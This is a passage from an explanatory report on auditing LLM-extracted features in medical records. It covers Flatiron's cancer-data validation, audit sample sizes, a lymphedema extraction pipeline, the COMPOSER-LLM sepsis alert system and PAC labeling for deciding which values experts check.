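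At about a cent per note, LLM charges add up when records are long. Asking one question about each of the 279 notes in a typical Mount Sinai record would cost about $3.35 at GPT-4o's price, nearly as much as the $3.60 for a clinician to spend 3.6 minutes checking all of that patient's values. The actual price would be lower because Mount Sinai's notes are fairly short. Teams can also avoid much of the expense by asking about many variables at once, as Neuse and colleagues did, or by using keywords to select the notes that might contain a value, as Far and colleagues did for liver measurements. Keyword selection risks further omissions, because the LLM is never given notes that use different words.

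To catch the omissions, a person would have to read all 279 notes per patient. At 20 notes an hour, that would take about 14 hours per patient, or 14,000 hours for 1,000 patients, compared with 60 hours to review what the LLM found.

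## Cancer records: quality control by samples, rules and recalculation

Flatiron Health, a New York company that turns cancer patients' records into research data, has used LLMs to build a dataset of 373,524 Americans with prostate cancer. At Mount Sinai's 3.6 minutes per patient, checking all of it would take one clinician about 22,400 hours, or 13 years of work. Flatiron instead has experts read a few hundred records and relies on software and statistics for the rest.

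Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025) call this approach VALID (Validation of Accuracy for LLM/ML-Extracted Information and Data) in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*. It compares the LLM with expert abstractors on each variable, runs automatic checks for contradictory or implausible values, and tests whether the data reproduce known results. The team also compares accuracy across groups of patients.

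Flatiron sells the data that VALID evaluates. Cohen (2025), in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, writes that one aim is to assure clients that the data suit their purposes. Flatiron Health (2026) promotes the framework as a benchmark for cancer research. Flatiron's own staff reported the results below, mostly in short conference abstracts.

### Comparing the LLM with expert abstractors

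Two abstractors read each test record, so Flatiron can score the LLM and a human on the same patients. *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer ... Dataset* (Ward, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used test sets of 349 to 500 patients from the American data. The LLM's F1 score was 2.1% lower than the abstractors' for the first diagnosis (including its date) and for the diagnosis of metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread). It was 0.5% lower for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment.

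*Extending the Validation of Accuracy ... Framework Globally* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps of 2.6 and 2.3 percentage points for the two diagnosis dates, using 587 test patients in a British dataset of 13,901.

These figures are the gaps between the LLM's scores and the abstractors' scores, so they don't show how often either was wrong. If the abstractors scored 0.95, the LLM scored about 0.93, but if they scored 0.80, it scored about 0.78. Someone building a prediction model would need to know which is closer to the truth, but the abstracts don't include that information.

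The British comparison also counted any date within 30 days of the reference as correct. Cohen warns that an error of a few days can put events in the wrong order, so that a patient seems to start treatment before diagnosis. The comparison with abstractors would count such a date as correct.

An audit is more useful if reviewers record why two values disagree. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study of prostate MRI scans, sorts disagreements into ambiguous source text, mistakes by the human annotator and mistakes by the extraction system. Better instructions to the LLM can correct only its own mistakes. Ambiguous text limits the accuracy of any method, including review by a second person.

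### How many records an audit needs

Researchers who extract data from medical charts regard labelling a sample by hand as a major bottleneck, according to *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026). The sample size needed depends on the error rate the reviewer wants to rule out. A reviewer who finds no errors in *n* random checks can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, because the probability of finding no errors at a true error rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

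Showing that a feature's error rate is below 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors. If the reviewer finds one error in those 300, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% would take about 475 checks in total, with no further errors.

Checking 300 values for each of 20 features would take 100 hours at one minute per value. The total is the same whether the database has 10,000 patients or a million, which is the main advantage of sampling over full review. But the audit only estimates the error rate and doesn't correct errors outside the sample.

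Rare features need a different sample. If 2% of patients have a feature, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. An LLM that always answered "no" would be 98% accurate. Even an LLM that found all six could have a true recall as low as 61%.

Stratified sampling addresses this by dividing the patients into groups and sampling each separately. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have the feature, and the LLM flags 200 patients, 160 of them correctly. The 40 patients it missed are among the 9,800 it didn't flag. Besides sampling flagged and unflagged patients separately, the reviewer could also separate out the unflagged patients who have another sign of the feature, such as a related billing code or drug.

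| Group | Patients | Truly have the feature | Records checked | True cases expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM says "yes" | 200 | 160 | 100 | 80 |
| LLM says "no", but there is a related code or drug | 500 | 32 | 100 | about 6 |
| LLM says "no", and there is no other sign | 9,300 | 8 | 100 | about 0 |

The same 300 checks now yield about 86 true cases instead of six. The reviewer has to weight the results by group size. Each case found in the second group represents five patients, so six cases there imply that the LLM missed about 30.

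If 100 checks in the third group find no cases, up to about 3% of the group could still have the feature. That is 279 of 9,300 patients, more than the LLM found in total. Lowering that limit to 20 patients would take about 1,400 checks. Stratified sampling therefore works best when the codes, drugs or the LLM's own uncertainty scores pick out most of the missed cases.

Reviewers rarely know the best groups to sample in advance. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* describes reviewing charts in waves. The researchers used a pilot wave to revise their protocol and check that auditors agreed with one another before reviewing more charts.

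### What plausibility rules catch

Automatic rules cost almost nothing to run on every patient. One of the British checks used the fact that surgeons rarely remove the prostate when the cancer has already spread at diagnosis. In the LLM's data, 0.3% of these patients had had the operation, compared with 15.2% of those whose cancer spread later.

This is fairly strong evidence that the LLM rarely put patients whose cancer spread later into the first group by mistake. If 15.2% of these misplaced patients had had the operation, as in their correct group, they could make up at most about 2% of the first group, because a larger share would have pushed its surgery rate above 0.3%.

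The rule is much worse at catching the opposite error. If 10% of the patients in the second group belonged in the first, the second group's surgery rate would be 15.2% instead of about 17%, and nobody would notice. The LLM may also have used a mention of surgery to infer when the cancer had spread, in which case the two values would agree even if the inference was wrong.

The radiation oncology study described earlier, *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, shows how many errors such rules can miss. The LLM's diagnosis date did not match the reference for five of the ten test patients. Software could easily have flagged two of these dates, because one had 19 as the month and the other was 1 January 1901, the code for "not found". The other three were ordinary dates four to ten months from the correct ones.

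A rule can also flag a problem without showing which value is wrong. Ward and colleagues counted patients who had received more than one line of treatment while their metastatic cancer still responded to hormone therapy. The share of such patients was 3.3% higher in the LLM's data than in the abstracted data. The LLM may have split one course of treatment into two, or the abstractors may have missed some treatments. Someone would have to read the records to find out which.

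### Reproducing known results

Small errors in several variables can add up, so Flatiron also checks whether an analysis of the LLM's data gives the expected answer. For comparison, it uses data from human abstractors or from Britain's national cancer registry.

| Result | LLM data | Comparison data |
|---|---|---|
| Median survival, US patients on hormone-pathway drugs | 25.3 months | 24.4 months (abstractors) |
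| Median survival, US patients on PARP inhibitors | 15.8 months | 15.9 months (abstractors) |
| Median survival, UK patients on hormone-pathway drugs | 44.8 months | 42.3 months (abstractors) |
| Median survival, UK patients on taxane chemotherapy | 37.1 months | 37.0 months (abstractors) |
| One-year survival with stage IV cancer, UK | 85.4% | 84.3% (registry) |
| Cancer already metastatic at diagnosis, UK, 2021 | 18.6% | 16.4% (registry) |

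The survival figures are close enough for most research. *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (Cohen, Krismer and Magee, 2025), a study of 14 cancers, also reports that LLM and human data gave nearly identical estimates of how long patients lived before their cancer progressed.

The registry is the more independent test because Flatiron's abstractors did not produce it. Lhoste and colleagues describe the results as consistent, but the LLM's data contain 13% more patients with metastatic cancer at diagnosis, relative to the registry's figure. Flatiron's hospitals may treat sicker patients than the country as a whole, or the LLM may be labelling too many cancers as metastatic, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

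Matching averages are also weak evidence that the extracted data are accurate enough to predict individual risk. If the LLM dated the spread of cancer six months too early in half of the patients and six months too late in the other half, median survival might hardly change, but every patient would enter the prediction model with a wrong date. Replication is also possible only for questions that already have a trusted answer.

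### Errors concentrated in one group of patients

As with the two campuses in the head injury project, an overall score can hide poor performance in a small group. Suppose a fifth of the patients with metastatic cancer are 75 or older, and the LLM finds 85% of them and 95% of the younger patients. Its overall recall is 93%, which looks acceptable. *Responsible AI in action* (Ryals, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical example in which an LLM overlooks HER2-positive breast cancer (a type that responds to particular drugs) mainly in older women.

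*Fairness by design* (Estevez, Mbah and Sheikh, 2025) reports that when Flatiron used an LLM to identify breast cancer diagnoses, recall was lower for patients aged 75 and older than for those aged 50 to 64. Only the comparison with human abstractors, split by age, revealed this difference. The plausibility checks and the survival estimates were consistent with the human-abstracted data. If the older patients whom the LLM missed lived about as long as those it found, leaving them out would not change the survival estimate.

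Splitting the test set by age leaves even fewer patients in samples that are already small. If the test set contains 20 older patients with metastatic cancer and the LLM finds 18 of them, its recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A company that wants to compare age groups needs to include extra older patients in the test set.

For some research questions, LLM-extracted data and abstracted data lead to the same conclusion about differences between groups. *Assessing Bias in LLM-Extracted Real-World Data* (Mbah, Ho and colleagues, 2025) studied women with metastatic breast cancer. Black patients received biomarker tests at 0.89 times the rate of White patients in the LLM's data and 0.91 times in the abstracted data. Their death rate was 1.27 times that of White patients in the LLM's data and 1.34 times in the abstracted data.

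The two datasets could still share a bias. Flatiron's advisory board, which includes patients and community organisations, suggested looking for bias in the human-abstracted data too. If doctors document older patients' test results less clearly, abstractors and the LLM may miss the same results, and the LLM will then seem to treat all ages equally.

### A check in the middle of the pipeline

In *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, Fisher, Lakshmi and colleagues (2026) sampled the output of each LLM step, not just the final values. They studied lymphedema, a build-up of fluid that often follows cancer treatment, in almost 2.5 million notes from 6,090 Stanford patients.

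Software first kept the 149,332 notes that contained the word "lymphedema". GPT-5 then selected 32,288 notes from 2,858 patients that discussed the condition. It summarised each note, combined the summaries for each patient, and extracted 22 variables.

When the team tested the first version of the extraction step, most variables were more than 90% accurate. But accuracy was only 78% for compressive wraps, a type of bandage, and 82% for pneumatic pumps, which squeeze fluid out of a limb, because GPT-5 had misidentified what counted as each treatment. An average would have hidden these low scores, since it would still have been about 95% if the other 20 variables had been 97% accurate.

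The team added examples to the instructions for wraps and clarified the wording for pumps. In a new sample of 50 patients, both variables matched the note summaries every time. The reviewers then compared the values for 25 of these patients with the original notes and found two wrong pump values. Both had matched the summaries, so the information was most likely lost or distorted before the final extraction, and a check against the summaries alone could not have found the errors.

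The filtering step may have discarded thousands of useful notes. GPT-5 rejected about 117,000 notes, and reviewers found useful information in 3 of the 100 they checked. At that rate, about 3,500 rejected notes would contain useful information, though with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from about 700 to 10,000. Many of these notes probably repeat facts found elsewhere, so the number of patients with a wrong value would be smaller.

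The final accuracy against the original notes was 98%, but each variable was checked in 25 patients. Twelve of the 22 variables had no errors, though by the 3/*n* rule each could still be wrong for up to about 12% of patients. The reviewers saw GPT-5's answers while they checked them, which may have made omissions harder to notice, as in the experiment by Levy and colleagues. They also did not search the notes that lacked the word "lymphedema", so both they and GPT-5 would have missed a note that mentioned only "wraps for leg swelling".

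### When the reference values are wrong or incomplete

An audit also depends on the values it treats as correct. In the radiation oncology study, a medical physicist found the 7.5% error rate in routine data by verifying the entries for the ten test patients. Most of the corrections were to the date of diagnosis or the date of the first assessment of how well the patient coped with daily life. A perfect LLM would have seemed to be wrong 7.5% of the time if it had been compared with the uncorrected entries.

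Some of the human errors were omissions. Among the 90 patients used to develop the instructions, the researchers looked at 24 for whom staff had left the date of that first assessment blank. The notes contained the date for 23 of them. The researchers credit the LLM with finding all 23 dates, but their detailed results show it gave the correct date for only 14.

Neither source was reliable enough to correct the other automatically. An expert could reread the notes wherever the two disagreed, which would have meant checking about 16% of the values in this study. This would miss any errors that staff and the LLM shared. The LLM was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so a current model would probably produce fewer disagreements.

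The reference standard in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data from breast cancer* (Hart and Bergamaschi, 2026) has a different weakness. Experts annotated 90 pathology reports, producing 6,651 records that each pair a field with its correct value. The best of seven LLMs extracted 87.7% of these values correctly, and the worst 61.8%.

The experts recorded only the fields present in a report and did not mark the others as absent. If an LLM invented a tumour measurement, there was no reference value to compare it with. Hart and Bergamaschi acknowledge that they therefore could not calculate precision or the false positive rate.

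The system has 229 possible fields, so the 90 reports could have up to about 14,000 untested blanks, though many fields apply only to certain types of report. If the best LLM had filled in 5% of those blanks, it would have added about 700 false values to its 5,831 correct ones without changing its score. An expert check of 300 random blanks would have shown whether this was happening.

The team tested for false positives on 864 artificial examples, where the best LLM had a specificity of 99.5%. But recall was lower on real reports than on artificial ones, by 10 percentage points for the best LLM and 28 for the worst, so the specificity may not hold for real reports either.

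Deciding which items should be blank can be difficult. In *Evaluation of large language model (LLM) based clinical abstraction*, a study of lung cancer records from the data company Tempus, the LLM supplied values for 38.5% of the biomarker items that two abstractors had both left blank, compared with 4.9% for other items. The main reason was that the LLM often included results from Tempus's own tests, while the abstractors' rules limited them to results from other laboratories. A more precise feature definition would remove many of these disagreements without anyone rereading a record.

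### Errors that code can correct

Some errors don't need a human check. In the heart risk study by Ferreira Santos and colleagues, recalculating the risk in a spreadsheet raised every LLM's agreement with the cardiologists' panel to at least 0.85.

Having a doctor review the risk categories would probably have helped less. Eight doctors classified the same 30 invented patients, and their agreement with the panel was 0.52, compared with 0.69 for the best LLM. The doctors' figure covers all 30 patients and the spreadsheet's covers only 20, so the two are not directly comparable, but the difference is large.

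Software can also detect some of these errors without an expert's help and without recalculating the risk. The researchers compared each LLM's risk category with the percentage it had estimated. If the percentage falls in the "high" range for the patient's age but the LLM has written "low-to-moderate", at least one of the two is wrong.

The recalculation still depends on the extracted values. Smoking status was the least accurate of the formula's inputs, with an F1 score of 0.94, and recalculating in a spreadsheet does not reveal when a smoker has been recorded as a non-smoker. Someone also has to decide whether the formula applies to each patient. Ten of the 30 patients had conditions such as diabetes or existing heart disease, for which the guidelines assign a risk category directly.

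The code can also contain errors, which affect every patient who meets the same conditions. *A Multimodal Type 2 Diabetes Registry on DHIS2* (2026) explains that rerunning the same code cannot reveal these errors, so its team wrote a separate program to recalculate blood sugar measures for 200 randomly selected patients. If the two programs agreed on all 200, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of patients had a discrepancy. If they disagreed, correcting the faulty code would fix the values for everyone.

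## Sepsis alerts: features generated during live care

Flatiron can audit a sample of its records before anyone uses the data, but in an emergency department an LLM-generated feature can affect a patient's care within the hour. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment improves the chances of survival. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, which reads notes while the patient is still in the department and helps determine whether to warn staff. Nobody checks its features before it sends or withholds a warning.

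### The LLM reads only the uncertain cases

The older part of the system, COMPOSER, is a neural network that uses structured data such as vital signs, blood tests and medications. Every hour it scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. It is designed to label unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of guessing (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). UC San Diego compared more than 6,000 admissions from before and after two of its emergency departments introduced COMPOSER. Deaths in hospital among patients with sepsis were 17% lower afterwards, in relative terms.

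In the version with an LLM, COMPOSER's score determines what happens next:

- Below 0.5, the system sends no alert.
- From 0.5 to 0.75, the LLM reads the notes, and the system sends an alert only if the LLM's answers support it.
- Above 0.75, the system sends an alert whatever the notes contain.

The LLM is Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that runs inside the hospital's own cloud system. It answers yes/no questions about roughly 50 signs, such as fever or fluid in the lungs. For each sign, software first picks the five most relevant passages from the notes. The LLM then answers three times, giving a short reason each time, and the majority answer becomes the feature value.

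A formula uses these values to rank 19 conditions: severe sepsis and 18 others that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. It is a form of Bayes' rule:

P(condition | signs) = P(condition) × P(signs | condition) / P(signs)

The software calculates P(signs | condition) by multiplying the probabilities of each sign in patients with that condition, as if the signs were independent. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis ranks in the top five and the LLM has answered "yes" to "suspicion of bacterial infection".

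The LLM can therefore wrongly silence an alert by reporting signs of other conditions that the patient does not have, which may push sepsis below fifth place. A single wrong "no" about infection also silences the alert. Missing information may have the same effect, because in the team's sample outputs the LLM answers "no" when the notes don't mention a blood culture. If it treats infection the same way, a patient whose doctor suspects an infection but has not yet written that down will get no alert. A later note can reverse the decision at the next hourly score, but treatment may have been delayed by then.

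Some of the formula's numbers are also worth an expert's review. Shashikumar and Nemati's *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis* lists the probabilities for a simpler version that scores sepsis alone. In patients with sepsis, fever has a probability of 0.9, low blood pressure 0.05 and organ dysfunction 0, although organ dysfunction is part of the definition of sepsis. An automatic search for the best performance on past patients probably produced these values. Taken literally, the zero would rule out sepsis whenever the LLM found organ dysfunction, so the software may ignore that sign. A clinician could question all nine numbers in the list in a few minutes.

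Using the LLM selectively saves money. The system called the LLM about ten times a day, so the team could switch off its server between calls. That server cost $5.67 an hour, or $136 for a full day. Shashikumar and Nemati found that a smaller model, Llama-3 8B, did about as well in the simpler version on a server costing $1.21 an hour.

### Fewer false alarms in two evaluations

The team tuned the system on visits from September 2023 and tested it on visits from October to December. Shashikumar and Nemati report 1,320 test visits, about 215 of them (16.3%) by patients with sepsis. The system then ran on live data for 754 visits between 1 May and 15 June 2024, including 139 by patients with sepsis. This second test was in silent mode, so the system recorded its alerts without showing them to staff.

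| | Recall | Precision | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past visits, COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
| Past visits, with the LLM | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |
| Silent live test, COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| Silent live test, with the LLM | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

At the rates seen in the silent test, a unit with 20 patients like these would have a false alarm about every six hours with the LLM and one every hour and a half without it. The similar results in both periods are encouraging because notes are often incomplete during live care.

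The absolute figures are probably too favourable. The study includes only patients who scored above 0.5 at least once, so patients with sepsis whom COMPOSER always scored lower do not count as missed. The rule for counting alerts is also lopsided. An alert for a patient with sepsis counts as correct if sepsis ranks anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counts as false only if sepsis ranks first, even though a nurse would receive an alert in either case.

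The simpler version does not rank conditions, so this rule should not affect it. In the silent test, it had a precision of 36.3% and 0.020 false alarms per patient-hour, with almost the same recall. The LLM therefore seems to reduce false alarms, but the added benefit of considering other conditions is uncertain.

Shashikumar and colleagues also tried asking the LLM directly whether each uncertain patient had sepsis. Recall fell from the full system's 72.1% to 34.4%, and precision was 35.1%. Scores above 0.75 still triggered alerts automatically in that test, so these alerts can have identified at most 34.4% of the patients with sepsis. More than half of the full system's correct alerts therefore depended on the LLM's answers about individual signs.

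### Correct alerts that the LLM withheld

The LLM may have removed some correct alerts even though recall hardly changed. COMPOSER alone sends alerts from a score of 0.6, while the LLM version considers patients from 0.5. Correct alerts added between 0.5 and 0.6 could therefore make up for correct alerts removed between 0.6 and 0.75.

*Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM* reports results by score range, which allows the two effects to be separated. The counts below are approximate and assume 215 patients with sepsis.

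| Scores the LLM decides | Recall | Precision | Patients with sepsis who got an alert | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (COMPOSER alone) | 72.9% | 22.6% | 157 | 537 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 82.5% | 24.9% | 177 | 535 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 73.9% | 38.4% | 159 | 255 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 (chosen) | 72.1% | 52.9% | 155 | 138 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 65.1% | 64.5% | 140 | 77 |

When the LLM decided only cases with scores from 0.5 to 0.6, about 20 more patients with sepsis got an alert, with no increase in false alarms. Extending its range to 0.75 removed about 400 false alarms but also removed correct alerts for about 22 patients. Recall looks unchanged because the number of patients who lost a correct alert nearly equals the number who gained one.

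Removing 18 false alarms for each correct alert lost may be a good trade, since staff who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them. Extending the range again, to 0.8, would remove only about four false alarms for each correct alert lost. A hospital that considers missed sepsis the greater danger could instead use the LLM only to add alerts, as in the table's second row.

The LLM may have misread the notes of patients whose alerts were withheld, or it may have read them correctly before anyone had recorded a sign of infection. Someone would have to read those notes to tell the two cases apart, and the team does not report doing so.

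### What chart review of the false alarms found

Two doctors who co-wrote the study reviewed false alarms by reading the charts of 50 patients who had set off an alert but did not meet the definition of sepsis. They judged that 31 of the patients (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection at the time of the alert. The study's abstract describes these 31 patients as having infections, but later tests can rule out a suspected infection.

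The blog post *COMPOSER-LLM* argues that counting these alerts as useful raises the system's "effective" precision above 80%. The arithmetic is right, but it changes the target from sepsis to suspected infection, and a doctor who already suspects an infection may learn little from the alert. The result also comes partly from the system's design, because in uncertain cases the system sends an alert only if the LLM finds a suspicion of infection.

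The notes seem to add information beyond the doctors' own suspicions. Among past patients for whom doctors had already ordered a blood culture and antibiotics, the LLM raised precision from 55.4% to 80.1%, while recall stayed at about 75%. The lopsided counting rule may have inflated this gain too.

If the patient's score in any of the other 19 false alarms was between 0.5 and 0.75, the LLM must have answered "yes" to the infection question where the doctors concluded "no". Shashikumar and colleagues do not report how many of the 19 were in that range, so the review does not give an error rate for this feature.

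In a separate check, two doctors compared the LLM's answers with the charts of 50 patients and found no "significant hallucinations". The team gives no error rate for this check either, and looking for invented facts can miss facts that the LLM left out.

In one published example, Mixtral's output listed a patient as having neither low blood pressure nor a fast pulse, then cited both as evidence of organ dysfunction. Software could flag this kind of contradiction immediately. Taking the majority of three answers helps only when the errors vary between runs. In another example, all three answers cited an abnormal white cell count as evidence of organ dysfunction, although the standard score uses platelets.

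### Who could catch an error in time

Both chart reviews took place after the event, so they can help improve the system but can't protect the patients involved. The LLM handles ten cases a day with about 50 signs each, so a person who verified every feature before the system acted would have to check about 500 answers a day. At one minute per answer, that is more than eight hours of work, spread across day and night.

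There is also little time for verification. In the silent test, half of the patients with sepsis developed it within 2.3 hours of arriving at triage, and COMPOSER does not start scoring until two hours after triage. A doctor could more realistically check only the infection answer, and only when a "no" would silence an alert. With ten LLM cases a day, this would take minutes, but someone would have to be available at any hour.

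In live use, a nurse sees a message that the patient is at risk of severe sepsis and reviews the case with a doctor. They can examine the patient and dismiss a false alarm, but the message, as the team describes it, does not list the features behind the alert. Showing the ranked conditions might help, because in the silent test the patient's actual diagnosis was among the top five for 73% of the false alarms.

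*Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* uses "human-in-the-loop" for arrangements in which a person reviews an AI's output and decides how to use it. COMPOSER-LLM fits that description when it sends an alert, but staff have no output to review when the LLM silences one. If the LLM does so by mistake, a doctor may still recognise the sepsis independently, but nothing draws attention to the error. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues more broadly that nominal human oversight is insufficient if clinicians lack time to question outputs or cannot reliably detect errors.

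### Why auditing the alerts that fired is not enough

An audit of the alerts that fired can measure precision but not recall. If the hospital let the LLM decide scores up to 0.8 instead of 0.75 (the last two rows of the table above), auditors would see precision rise from 53% to 65%, but not that 15 more patients with sepsis no longer got an alert.

*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, reports the first results from live use. It compares the two emergency departments before and after they switched to COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024. The share of alerts to which clinicians replied "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. This suggests that staff found the alerts more credible, but clinicians can't reply to alerts that were wrongly silenced, so the share could fall even further if the system silenced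 too many.

The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant. This figure could reveal harm from silenced alerts only if it covers all patients with sepsis, including those without an alert, and the researchers do not specify whether it does. Alerts rose from about 127 a month to 247, although the silent test had suggested a fall. The abstract contains no explanation for the rise, and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of event.

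A hospital could look for silenced alerts directly by reviewing the charts of patients who had uncertain scores, got no alert and later met the definition of sepsis. The three-month test on past visits included about 60 such patients. Reviewing all their charts would take about ten hours, assuming ten minutes per chart.

Even that list would be incomplete, because the study counted patients as having sepsis only if they had a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. A patient whose infection every doctor missed would be recorded as not having sepsis. Auditors would therefore also need to read a sample of the remaining cases in which the LLM withheld an alert.

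Live alerts can also change the reference standard. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient count as a sepsis case, so the alert then looks correct. Silent mode avoids this problem because doctors don't see the alerts.

### Oversight after launch

Checks like these have to continue as long as a system is in use, because patients, staff and the way doctors write notes all change. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, a short article (Yesil, November 2026), describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing.

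Yesil does not name the review, its authors or the 12 systems, so readers cannot check which kinds of AI it covered or what counted as a formal mechanism. The evidence also does not fully support the article's headline, because some of the hospitals may have had oversight that the studies did not report.

*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applies a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service. Plans for monitoring the AI and rules for when to stop using it were less complete at launch than the arrangements for data governance and procurement. The researchers did not test whether different assessors would give the same ratings. They found that staff often had no clear way to raise a disagreement with the AI. For a sepsis system, staff would need a way to raise concerns about patients who got no alert as well as alerts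 they think are wrong.

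## Labels with an error guarantee: deciding which values an expert must check

COMPOSER-LLM uses an LLM only for patients whose sepsis scores are uncertain. A team can similarly use an LLM's own uncertainty to decide which feature values an expert should check. Teams often pick a cut-off by judgement, such as accepting every value for which the LLM gives a confidence of at least 90%, but then they don't know how many of the accepted values are wrong.

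*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) presents a method called PAC labeling. It uses a random sample of expert checks to set the cut-off so that the share of wrong values in the finished dataset very probably stays below a limit the team chooses.

### How PAC labeling sets the cut-off

The method needs an uncertainty score for each of the LLM's values, which is a number that is higher when the LLM is less sure. In their main tests, Candès and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o how confident it was. The team then chooses an error limit, ε, and an acceptable probability of breaking it, α. The guarantee is:

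(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*Y*ᵢ, *Ỹ*ᵢ) ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − α

Here *n* is the number of cases, *Y*ᵢ is the expert's value for case *i*, and *Ỹ*ᵢ is the value in the finished dataset. For yes/no features, ℓ is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match. With ε and α both at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the values are wrong.

The procedure has five steps:

1. An expert supplies the values for a random sample of cases from the whole dataset.
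2. For each possible cut-off, software counts the sampled cases in which the LLM's uncertainty is at or below the cut-off and its value is wrong. It divides this count by the size of the whole sample.
3. Software adds a margin for sampling error. The result is an upper bound on the error that this cut-off would leave in the dataset.
4. Starting from the lowest cut-off, software moves up until the upper bound first exceeds ε.
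5. The team accepts the LLM's values below that point and escalates the rest, meaning that an expert supplies them.

Step 2 divides by the whole sample because the escalated values count as correct.

The proof relies on the total error never falling as the cut-off rises, because a higher cut-off accepts more of the LLM's values. The true error therefore first exceeds the limit at a single point, and stopping at or before that point is safe. The point's location is unknown, but the procedure can pass it only if the upper bound there is below the limit while the true error is above it. With a valid 95% upper bound, this happens at most 5% of the time, so the whole search has at most a 5% chance of failing, even if it tries thousands of cut-offs. Because only the test at that point matters, the individual tests don't have to be made stricter, as they usually do when researchers run thousands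 of them.

The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are poor. The random sample includes values about which the LLM was confident, so if many of those are wrong, the upper bound rises and experts must check more values, which increases the cost.

### An example with 500 checks

Suppose a team has 10,000 values, wants an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, and has an expert check 500 randomly chosen values. If *p* is the share of the 500 that are both accepted and wrong, a simple upper bound on the error is *p* + 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500).

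| | One cut-off | The next cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted values that are wrong, out of 500 checked | 15 | 20 |
| Estimated error | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Upper bound | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Decision | Accept | Stop |

If 60% of the 10,000 values fall below the stopping point, experts supply the other 4,000. They have already checked about 300 of the accepted values as part of the sample, for a total of 4,300. At one minute each, that takes about 72 hours, compared with 167 hours for checking every value.

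The 4.0% estimate is below the limit, but 500 checks are too few to rule out a true error above 5%. With 2,000 checks and the same estimate, the upper bound would be 4.7% and the team could accept more values. The larger sample would take up to 25 more hours, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more time than that.

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is slightly too optimistic. Candès and colleagues repeated each of their text tests 1,000 times. With this formula, the 95th percentile of the error was 5.2% to 5.9%, just over the 5% limit. With a stricter bound, it was 3.8% to 4.6%. In the example above, an exact calculation gives upper bounds of roughly 4.6% and 5.8%, so the decisions would be the same.

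### Savings with GPT-4o

In the text tests, GPT-4o judged the political bias of news articles, whether headlines treat global warming as a serious concern, and whether texts contain misinformation. The table compares PAC labeling, using the stricter bound, with two fixed cut-offs. "Saved" is the share of cases that needed no expert label.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | PAC labeling | Accept above 90% confidence | Accept above 95% confidence |
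|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias | 37.7% error | 13.8% saved, 4.1% error | 17.8% saved, 3.0% error | 8.4% saved, 1.1% error |
| Global warming | 24.8% error | 28.1% saved, 4.6% error | 62.5% saved, 10.1% error | 25.1% saved, 0.8% error |
| Misinformation | 18.6% error | 18.1% saved, 3.8% error | 50.4% saved, 7.1% error | 2.7% saved, 0.1% error |

With the 90% cut-off, the error rate exceeded the 5% limit in two of the three tasks. GPT-4o was wrong on about 16% of the headline labels for which it stated more than 90% confidence. The 95% cut-off always kept errors within the limit but saved almost no expert work on the misinformation task. A team choosing either cut-off in advance could not have known which of these results it would get.

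PAC labeling itself saves only a modest amount of expert labeling. If a team had known that GPT-4o was wrong about 18.6% of the misinformation texts, it could have accepted a random 27% of the labels and had an error of 5%, without using confidence scores. PAC labeling saved less than that because it had to use expert labels to learn the error rate and leave a margin for chance. GPT-4o's stated confidence was also a weak guide to which labels were wrong.

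Better scores raise the savings. For political bias, Candès and colleagues sorted the articles into five groups by news source and used a small expert-labelled set to correct GPT-4o's confidence in each group, which raised the saving from 13.7% to 16.7%. The gain was larger when software learned whether to use GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article. GPT-4o alone saved 14% and Claude alone saved 8%, but together they saved 42%. But the team also trained new uncertainty scores, so some of that gain may not have required a second model.

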